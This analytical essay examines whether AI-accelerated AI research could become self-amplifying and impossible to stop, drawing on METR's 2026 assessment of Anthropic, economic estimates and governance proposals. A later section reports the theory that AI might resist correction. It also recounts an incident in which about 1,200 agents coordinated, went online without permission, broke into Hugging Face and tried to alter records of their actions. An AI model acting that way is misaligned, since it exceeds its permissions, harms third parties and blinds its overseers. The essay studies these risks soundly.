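| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on AECI | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same models under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

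All of these figures are above 1, which is fairly good evidence of some acceleration. The evidence for a doubling is much weaker, because 2 is well inside each range and the estimate that includes other developers is well below 2.

METR offers two explanations for that lower estimate. If Anthropic's earlier scores understated what its models could do, the later rise looks steeper than it was, and the true speed-up may be closer to 1.4. But if other companies tune their models more heavily for benchmarks, the figure of 1.9 from Anthropic's models alone may be the better guide. The scores alone can't show which explanation is right.

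METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace of progress doubled, AI by itself would then have raised it to 1.8 times the old pace. This still fits Anthropic's policy, which requires only that automation plausibly cause a substantial part of the doubling.

METR could "confidently" rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR also found no shortage of compute or data holding Anthropic back. The story reports METR's view that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon.

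### What outsiders cannot check

METR's agreement with Anthropic allowed the company to remove any non-public information from METR's account, and allowed METR to disclose the removals. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other AI developers move faster. This concern is reasonable if the evidence describes what makes training work, since publishing it might well speed up the whole industry. But without that evidence, readers have to take the most important parts of the assessment on trust.

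The public can examine the benchmark trend, but not METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI or its analysis of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic also removed forecasts of how future models will score. The missing forecasts matter because the company based its announcement of 10 November partly on what it expects from future models. It has not told investors which models it means, how much acceleration it expects from them or when.

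The unpublished evidence may not be conclusive either. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Publishing all of it would let more people join the debate but might not settle the question.

### From twice the pace to ten times the labour

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that if AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. She infers from a doubled pace, in three steps, that AI has multiplied labour by about ten.

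Cotra first separates two sources of AI progress, more training compute and better methods. If training compute is growing no faster than before, better methods must supply all of the extra progress. If methods used to supply one of every two units of progress, then to double the total to four they must now supply three, so they must improve three times as fast. If they used to supply two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Her range is therefore 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

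To get from methods to labour, Cotra assumes that labour and compute for experiments are about equally important and have an elasticity of substitution of one. Research output is then proportional to the square root of labour when compute is fixed, so a company needs four times the labour to double its output and nine times the labour to triple it.

This step depends heavily on the elasticity. Two estimates from company data are 2.58 and about zero, so the table shows what other values would imply, again with labour and compute weighted equally.

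| Elasticity | Labour needed to double software progress | To triple it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | no amount is enough | no amount is enough |
| 0.9 | 4.2 times | 10.5 times |
| 1 (Cotra's assumption) | 4 times | 9 times |
| 2 | 3.3 times | 6.1 times |

If the elasticity were as low as 0.5, as in the top row, no amount of extra labour could have doubled the pace of software progress. So if METR is right about the speed-up, either labour can replace compute more easily than that, or something else contributed. AI might have reduced the compute each experiment needed, or Anthropic might have run more experiments. Rijo reports that the company spent $5 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026. Some of that presumably served customers, but any that went on extra experiments would reduce the labour needed to explain the speed-up. METR's statement about compute, as reported, concerns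 the compute used for training.

Cotra's last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so a company needs more and more labour to keep up the new pace. Suppose several months of fast progress have made further improvements 20% harder to find than they would otherwise have been. The company then needs 20% more research output, which takes 44% more labour under the square-root rule. This raises the required increase in labour from sevenfold to about tenfold. Cotra settles on "maybe" ten times and adds that the real figure could be substantially higher or lower.

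By this she means that researchers do in one day what would otherwise take them ten. That would be worth more than giving each of them nine extra colleagues, because ten people don't do ten times as much valuable work per hour as one. She finds it striking that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times from internal models. Such reports are among the least reliable evidence available, so their agreement with the tenfold figure is less impressive than it looks.

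Another METR researcher, Kwa (2026), used a different method and reached a more modest conclusion. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa tried several standard economic models, and all of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher gets done. This assumes that a line of code is as good and does as much as one written before 2025. If AI writes longer code for the same job, the estimate is too high. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

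### Whether a tenfold speed-up would mean self-amplification

Cotra argues that the acceleration could compound, since better AI would speed up the researchers still more. She finds that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. For that to happen, AI's contribution would have to keep growing fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty of the research, and a tenfold increase in labour would not by itself show that it can.

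A rough calculation suggests why. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the loop would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch index added about 15% to research effort. Anthropic's recent trend on METR's graph is 29 points a year, according to *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of comments on the forum LessWrong (dprkay, 2026). Suppose that over one year of that trend, AI went from giving researchers no help to speeding them up tenfold, and that a point on METR's graph means about the same as a point on the Epoch index. Each point then added about 8% to research effort, which corresponds to a feedback gain of only about one half.

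But if nearly all of the speed-up came in the last six months, each point added about 16%, and the gain was slightly above one. We can't tell which of these cases is right from the published figures. A company that could chart its researchers' productivity month by month might be able to tell, but it would need a much better measure of productivity than anyone has published.

### Other explanations for the faster scores

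METR thinks that factors other than AI contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale training in reasoning a year after OpenAI did. OpenAI's scores on the Epoch index began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when companies were introducing reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited coding agents with that change, because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's scores show no such change in 2024 but one of about the same size in late 2025.

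This is a good explanation for the start of the acceleration. That the faster pace has lasted for a year does not by itself suggest a continuing cause such as AI's help, because OpenAI's faster pace lasted as well. METR's reasons for thinking that AI has since become the main cause are in the redacted material. If Anthropic's pace now climbs well beyond double, nostalgebraist's explanation will be much less plausible, because a single change in training methods should not produce a second break in the trend.

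The trend is also hard to interpret because the Mythos models formed a new family above Opus, previously Anthropic's largest. dprkay finds that a one-off jump with Mythos, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace, fits METR's data quite well. METR argues against a jump alone, but a jump combined with a smaller acceleration is harder to rule out. Mowshowitz agrees that the public models alone could suggest a single step at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but thinks the unreleased models' scores rule this out. Outsiders cannot test those models, so here too they depend on Anthropic's figures.

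METR's conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. AI may have improved more slowly at work without a clear right answer, and Epoch AI's test of research ability suggests that it has. In one of the studies listed in METR's *Notes*, software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard benchmark's tests. AI's research skills are also becoming harder to measure, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

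There is still an acceleration after accounting for these objections, but they make a 50% increase in pace easier to believe than a doubling caused by AI alone.

### Why people inside the process are poor instruments

METR's 2025 trial is the main reason to distrust researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, with AI allowed or forbidden at random for each task. Afterwards they believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but they had actually taken about 20% longer with it.

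The two figures come from the same people doing the same tasks, so the programmers were wrong even about whether AI had helped. One plausible reason is that waiting for a model and correcting its work feels less tiring than writing code, so time seems to pass faster. The trial is weak evidence of how useful the models of late 2026 are, because they are far better than the ones the programmers used, and because the programmers were working on large, familiar projects, where an early assistant probably helped least.

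*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes problems with a larger trial that METR began in August 2025 to update the result with newer tools. Many developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. AI probably helped these developers most, so the trial would tend to underestimate AI's benefits. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who volunteered, and it could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

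The more useful AI becomes, the harder it is to find people willing to work without it for comparison. Staff might even refuse to go back to an older model.

Surveys avoid this difficulty but bring back the original one. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey as part of its case that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. In a review published in May, METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence either way because the sample was too small, the questions too coarse, and the framing poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

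The reviewers' deeper objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly accelerate research before it could automate all of it. By November, METR thought it was seeing something close to this. The reviewers still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, because of other evidence that had appeared since its release. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that, besides the survey, Anthropic relied on internal tests and on monitoring for signs of acceleration, which it had not made public.

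Anthropic's staff have reported increasingly large speed-ups. According to *wunan's shortform*, an earlier system card gave a median speed-up of 2 among heavy users and a mean above 3, which suggests that a few people gave very high answers. A later survey gave a figure of 4, and Cotra cites informal reports of about 12. If people always exaggerated by the same factor, their answers would still show whether the speed-up was growing. But the questions and the people answering them changed, and nobody knows whether the exaggeration stayed the same.

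Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks exactly what the question was and how long people spent answering it. Both details matter. An engineer who writes code four times as fast, but spends only a quarter of the day writing it, gets through the whole day's work about 1.2 times as fast. Someone who answers a vague question in ten seconds might give either figure.

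People with no stake in the company have not been reliably better at estimating the speed-up. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team did not expect to find a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Outsiders see only the public models, so they can underestimate AI's effect, while programmers who use AI can overestimate it because they notice the help more than the delays.

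### What went unrecognised

Most of the delay at Anthropic came from ambiguous measurements. In the summer of 2026, the company's measurements of its pace of progress were close to the threshold of 2, and reasonable people disagreed about whether it had been reached. A more precise method would have helped, but it would have had to distinguish 1.97 from 2 in data that give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the choice of analysis.

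Some of the acceleration could only have become clear afterwards. If 29 points a year is 1.9 times the old pace, the old pace was about 15, and the faster trend pulls ahead by a little over a point a month. dprkay found gaps of 1.6 to 1.7 points between internal models and public ones with the same date. The extra progress would take about six weeks to exceed even that difference, and establishing a trend would take several more models. Each score also reflects research that people finished before the model's training ended. Anthropic acknowledged this delay when it told investors that much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators. It can decide sooner by acting on expectations, as it allows itself to do, but only if its forecasts are good.

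Secrecy lengthened the delay for people outside Anthropic. METR judged that the public August report understated the acceleration, and readers learned only in November how close the private estimate was to 2. But nobody inside the company seems to have been hiding a clear answer, since its researchers were uncertain and most of those consulted leaned towards "no".

No company has published a measurement of the feedback gain, which is how much further improvement each improvement causes. Anthropic knows roughly how fast its models are improving, and METR has guessed how much of the acceleration is due to AI, but neither figure measures the gain. If the gain passed one in 2026, no published measurement could have detected it.

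The case therefore supports premise 3 in a limited form. People with excellent access could not tell at the time whether the company had crossed its own threshold, but within months they recognised that it was at least close. Anthropic is now "evaluating the implications", according to Zinner. Its policy calls for stronger security, more thorough tests of its models, records of critical AI development work, and the use of AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems. Anthropic also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but says it cannot commit to following them alone.

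## What would make the process impossible to stop

Anthropic recognised months late that its research had accelerated, but when it did, it could still have cancelled its next training run. Late recognition leads to disaster only if people can no longer act on it. Premise 4 is that nobody can stop or reverse the process once it has crossed the threshold.

### What a point of no return is

In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo argues that people should plan around the point of no return, not the date when machines might take over, which forecasters often ask about. The point of no return is when people who want to reduce the risk from AI lose the ability to reduce it significantly.

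Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks the point of no return could come years before any visible takeover. In one of his examples, a laboratory has a superhuman AI safely contained, but nobody knows how to give it human aims, and rivals are about to build and release their own. In another, fairly weak AI systems spread through the economy and earn so much money that attempts to slow them meet too much opposition. In a third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but it has made politics so tribal that no government will take the risk seriously.

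Kokotajlo's definition is about people's influence, which can be measured. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 80% if people do nothing, and 20% if they start on the best available plan today. Their influence is the difference, 60 percentage points. If each year of delay raises the 20% by ten points, that influence falls to 50 points after one year and to zero after six. No single day stands out, and Kokotajlo accepts that the loss may be gradual and may already have begun.

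People can also have little influence over a catastrophe because it is unlikely. If the chance of catastrophe is 3% whatever people do, they have almost no influence over it, but nobody would call that a point of no return. Premise 4 therefore requires that the catastrophe stay likely even under the best plan people could carry out.

It also matters whose plan we mean. Kokotajlo writes about people who work on AI risk, and they might lose all their influence while a president could still order a halt. "Cannot stop" can mean, in the strict sense, that no effort would work even if everyone agreed to it, or, in the practical sense, that an effort would work but the people who could make it won't. A practical point of no return can be just as deadly, but people can reverse it by changing their minds.

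### Event horizons and ice sheets

The event horizon of a black hole is a strict point of no return, because nothing that crosses it, not even light, can get back out. Yet a traveller falling into a very large black hole notices nothing special when crossing the horizon. At the horizon of the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, the pull on the traveller's feet exceeds the pull on the head by only about a ten-thousandth of Earth's gravity. After crossing, the traveller reaches the centre within about a minute, however powerful the rocket.

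A traveller falling into a black hole can't locate the event horizon by measuring the surroundings, because its exact position depends partly on what falls in later. Similarly, whether people have passed a point of no return for AI this year depends on what they will be able to do next year, so measuring today's models can't settle the question. But a law of nature prevents the traveller from escaping once past the horizon, while no law of nature forces a company to train its next model.

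OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Fortune (2025) took the event horizon to mean the point at which AI begins to improve itself. On that reading, Altman was claiming that self-improvement had begun, which leaves open whether anyone can stop it. He called the AI-assisted research of the time only a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement. He also urged society to agree on broad bounds for AI, which would be pointless if people had already lost control. Fifteen months later, he agreed that the industry needed to slow down.

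A melting ice sheet is a closer comparison because the loss can become inevitable long before it shows. The top of Greenland's ice is up to three kilometres above sea level, where the air is cold. As the surface melts, it sinks into air that is roughly 0.6°C warmer for every hundred metres of descent, so it melts faster. Once the climate passes a certain temperature, this can continue until most of the ice has gone, even with no further warming. The sea would eventually rise by about seven metres, but this would take many centuries or even thousands of years, so the people alive when the loss became inevitable might see little of it.

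Even here, passing the threshold doesn't immediately make the loss of the ice sheet inevitable. Models suggest that it could survive a period above the critical temperature if the climate cooled again soon enough. The feedback would be self-amplifying during that period, but people could still save the ice.

### Why a self-amplifying loop can still stop

AI research needs chips, electricity and the consent of the people who supply them. If any of these is lost, the loop stops, however high its gain.

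Stopping the process would not reverse it, though. The existing models would be as capable as before, and the researchers would remember how they had built them, so a company that restarted a year later would carry on from the same level. A halt therefore gives people more time, and it is much more useful before anyone has built a dangerous system than afterwards.

Stopping a loop takes time, so a company that can shut down its agents in a day can wait much longer before acting than a parliament that needs two years to pass a law. A point of no return therefore depends on who is trying to stop the loop as well as on the loop itself.

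Chan and colleagues calculate how fast the loop might run once AI does all the research. They start with software efficiency doubling in 4.5 months and use central estimates of the returns to research. Each doubling then takes about 76% as long as the last, and the pace of progress rises tenfold in about a year and a half. The calculation leaves out shortages of compute and data, so it may greatly overestimate the speed. If it is roughly right, a government that began drafting a law when full automation arrived would finish too late, so it would need the power to intervene before then.

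### Rivals who will not stop together

A company that could stop may not want to stop alone. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for an immediate slowdown in AI development. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly agreed and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

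A company can endorse a slowdown without slowing down, and what happens next depends on what each company wants most. Reliable inspections might be enough if each would prefer that everyone slowed down, and races only because it fears being the only one to slow. But if each would rather race while the others slowed, inspections would only reveal who was cheating, and someone would still have to punish them. The companies' financial incentives make this second case hard to rule out. ABC News reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) that Anthropic was preparing for a potentially record-breaking sale of shares, as was OpenAI until it postponed its own.

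Amodei argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. This is true for the leader if everyone slows by the same factor. Suppose a rival needs three months to reach the leader's present level. If both slow down fivefold, the rival needs fifteen months, which makes the leader safer. But the rival fares much worse, because the limit slows its attempt to catch up. This is one reason to expect trouble getting China to cooperate, which Amodei admitted would be difficult.

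Rivalry makes stopping impossible only in the practical sense. If the few companies and governments with enough chips agreed to stop, they could.

### Published models and methods

A company can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, even if it switches off its own computers. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download, are about four months behind the best closed ones. If the leading companies stopped and the developers of open models kept up their pace, the gap would close in about four months. Those developers might slow down, though, because they learn from the companies ahead of them.

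A downloaded model can't sustain the feedback loop without chips to run experiments and train a successor, and a government can find a large data centre more easily than a file. But this protection weakens as better software reduces the number of chips needed. If that number fell at the rate Tadepalli gives for running costs, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need only about 1,000 in four years, and officials might no longer be able to find it.

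Published methods are even harder to withdraw, because people remember them. This mechanism could eventually make a halt impossible in nearly the strict sense. But it works slowly, and anyone who tracks the cost of training can anticipate it.

### Economies that depend on AI

In an essay that SiliconANGLE (2026) reviewed, Amodei described a "trap" in which AI is "such a glittering prize" that civilisation finds it very difficult to impose any restraint on it. Kokotajlo's example of weak but profitable systems is similar. People could still physically turn the systems off, but a growing number of people would lose money if that happened.

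People can depend on AI and still control it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people who delegate work to AI may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. The danger comes when people can no longer realistically use these. A hospital that replaces its radiologists with AI can hire radiologists again next year, but probably not in thirty years if nobody has trained any.

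Stopping the loop doesn't require turning off the AI already in use. If a government banned the training of new models tomorrow, a hospital could keep using its present one. Investors would lose most, because they have paid for growth that would no longer come. Others could also come to depend on further progress if, for instance, banks needed ever better models to defend themselves against ever better attackers. A halt that also covered the attackers' suppliers would reduce that need, but banks would still have to defend themselves against models that criminals had already downloaded.

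### Governments that cannot act in time

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree. Political opposition is another obstacle. After the September calls for a slowdown, President Trump said that "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. ABC News reported that his administration did not want to lose its lead over China.

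But governments can change course quickly. Berkowitz described a surge of outrage among the public and in Congress that same week, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the technology. A president who refuses to act may also lose office. Political paralysis is therefore a point of no return only if it lasts until something more durable makes a halt impossible.

Losing the checks that let people replace their rulers would make the process impossible to stop. Chan and colleagues warn that automating key state functions could let someone seize power with fewer people's cooperation. A ruler who no longer needed officials or soldiers to obey could ignore elections and strikes. The power to halt AI research carries a related danger, because a government could use badly written rules to slow every company except the one it favours.

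### AI systems that resist correction

If people can still turn an AI off, mistakes in its training are bad but fixable. Scribner reports the theory that an advanced system might resist modification if staying in operation helped it achieve its goals. This needn't involve hatred or consciousness, because almost any long task goes better if the system carrying it out is still running. Sienicki and Sienicki accept this reasoning but add that it depends on the system and its constraints, so not every capable AI would necessarily resist.

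If recursive self-improvement leaves people doing less of the research, they will have fewer chances to find faults in AI systems and will gradually lose the skill to fix them. An AI that helps to build its successors might also pass its faults on to them. Ord warns that a single system with the wrong aims could deliberately corrupt all later ones.

In July 2026, OpenAI reported an incident involving about 1,200 agents it had set to work on separate cybersecurity tests. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet and be very hard to remove.

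The agents did not stop people from finding out, and outside investigators later examined their behaviour. Some people in the industry blame the companies more than the AI. Scribner cites as further evidence that outside security researchers broke into OpenAI the same month. Even an AI that nobody could remove from the internet would not necessarily keep improving itself, because training a large model requires many chips that exchange data very quickly, and scattered hijacked computers would be bad at this.

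This is still the mechanism to take most seriously because, unlike rivalry, dependence and paralysis, it could make stopping impossible even if every government and company agreed to stop. So far, the evidence shows that some agents evade restrictions, which is far short of an AI that people acting together could not shut down.

### Which of the three moments comes first

The original argument depends on the order of three events: the loop becomes self-amplifying, people see the effects, and stopping becomes impossible. If the loop becomes self-amplifying in month 0, with a gain of 1.5 per six-month pass, AI's extra contribution doubles about every ten months. If it adds 5% to the pace of research at first, and people notice when it adds 50%, they notice in month 34.

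| Order | Stopping becomes impossible | Time to act after people notice |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification, visible effects, no way to stop | month 60 | 26 months |
| Amplification, no way to stop, visible effects | month 30 | none |
| No way to stop, amplification, visible effects | a year before month 0 | none |

If stopping becomes impossible only in month 60, people have 26 months to act, just enough to pass a law that takes two years. They may waste that time, but they won't pass the point of no return without recognising it.

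The argument works only if stopping becomes impossible in month 30, after amplification has begun but before anyone sees its effects. In that month AI adds only about 38% to the pace of research, and it is hard to see how such a modest effect could leave everyone powerless to stop the process. But the gain might jump, so that weak effects became overwhelming within weeks, or AI systems might hide what they could do. A company might also keep its best models secret, though its own staff could still see the effects and stop.

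The events of 2026 make it less likely that stopping would become impossible before the effects were visible. Anthropic has publicly reported an acceleration, which could have occurred with a gain below one. If it did come from a self-amplifying loop, the effects are already visible, and the argument would require stopping to have become impossible before the announcement. Yet Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had postponed the main training run of its next model until at least January over safety and security concerns. The delay shows that people still decide when a leading model gets trained, though it doesn't prove that the whole industry could stop.

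In the remaining case, stopping becomes impossible before the loop starts to amplify itself. For example, two governments might each decide never to let the other lead in AI, and their richest companies might have become too important to restrain. From then on, nobody with the power to stop the research would use it. If the gain passed one a year later, even a perfect measurement of it would make no difference, because the people who could act on it would already have decided to carry on.

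This point of no return could easily pass unrecognised. Nobody measures a society's ability to stop, and the decisive event might be a treaty that diplomats failed to negotiate or a bill that never reached a vote. At first the point of no return would be only practical, and a change of government might reverse it. It would become strict if it lasted until AI systems could resist correction. This is probably the most likely way for the argument's conclusion to come true, because there is much evidence of political difficulty and little of AI that nobody could turn off. But the moment to worry about would then be political and would have little to do with the threshold in the feedback loop.

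### What people have proposed

Ord notes that restrictions such as his speed limits and enforced pauses could be laws, industry standards or a company's own rules. He also suggests reports on generation times, which would help outsiders see an acceleration sooner but wouldn't slow it.

A speed limit on capability growth would help keep the process stoppable, because systems would change less while governments prepared to act. If monthly growth in some measure of capability started at 10% and rose by 10 percentage points each month, the measure would grow about 300-fold in a year. With a limit of 5% a month, it would grow 1.8-fold, and a parliament that needed two years to act would face systems about three times as capable as when it began. Choosing the measure is difficult, since the same progress can look fast on one scale and slow on another. Companies would also have a reason to improve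 whatever capabilities the limit didn't cover.

Chan and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, first want governments to be able to see what happens inside the companies. Existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI that companies use for their own research or don't specify what to report. The researchers suggest standard reports to governments and auditors, and perhaps inspectors based at the companies, as at American nuclear power stations. They also suggest preparing ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres. These powers must exist before an explosion begins, they argue, because "the window for action may close" once it does.

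Amodei's plan starts with outside evaluators who would have offices, badges and laptops at the companies. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Among the international agreements Amodei proposes, he expects a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, to be the easiest, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement to be among the hardest.

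According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies have signed a statement calling for an international effort to develop tools to manage the speed of AI development. Kokotajlo's *AI 2040: Plan A* goes further and, according to Lawfare, sets out a policy pathway to delaying superintelligence.

In September 2026 Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development, and in November Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, as Reason (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. The narrower ban would need a careful definition, because some companies use the term for any AI contribution to better models and others only for fully autonomous improvement,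 according to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026). A ban on any AI contribution would outlaw how these companies already work, but a company could avoid a ban on fully autonomous improvement by having a person approve each step without really checking it.

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office set out his plan to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. An agreement on principles would not stop a training run, but it might make governments less afraid that restraining their own companies would let others race ahead.

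### What companies have done

OpenAI slowed the development of its Astra model in August 2026 over cybersecurity concerns. In September it shelved the release of a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to the Reuters story *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

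These decisions show that a leading company can still put safety ahead of a launch. But shelving a release affects customers more than the feedback loop, because a company can use a model for research without selling it. Postponing a training run, as Anthropic did, directly slows the loop by lengthening one pass. If a delay stretched a six-month pass to eight months and the gain stayed at 1.5, improvements would take about fourteen months to double instead of ten. The company would have to delay every later pass as well to keep this effect.

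Anthropic's delay was voluntary. In February 2026 it had dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, though it could still choose to pause. Critics cited that decision in the statement described in The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). A promise to pause matters most when a company would lose a lot by pausing, because managers are then most tempted to find reasons to continue. But a company that kept such a promise while its rivals raced might lose its lead to a more careless one.

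### Those who think the alarm is unfounded

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that a kind of recursive self-improvement has been going on for years, with people using one generation of models to write code for the next. He said attempts to have AI train better AI have brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, replied in the same article that companies are now much closer to such leaps, and called full autonomy "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". Thickstun is right that the loop has run for a long time without harm. That is good evidence about how the loop behaves when its gain is low, but little evidence about how it behaves once the gain has risen.

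Salvaggio doubts that a closed loop could keep improving. Agents that share the same training tend to converge on the same ideas, and he compares the result to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until only noise is left. Progress would require new input from outside, such as human judgement. If he is right, the loop would stop on its own. His argument is weaker where a program can check the results, because experiments then bring in new information even if every agent thinks alike.

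Other critics distrust the people warning of the danger. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of making a case for ending open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic, and EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) asked whether the slowdown was a safety pause or a strategic retreat. The suspicion is reasonable, since limiting the pace of research would help whichever company was ahead. It is a good reason for outsiders to write the rules and check that the leading companies obey them, but it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary.
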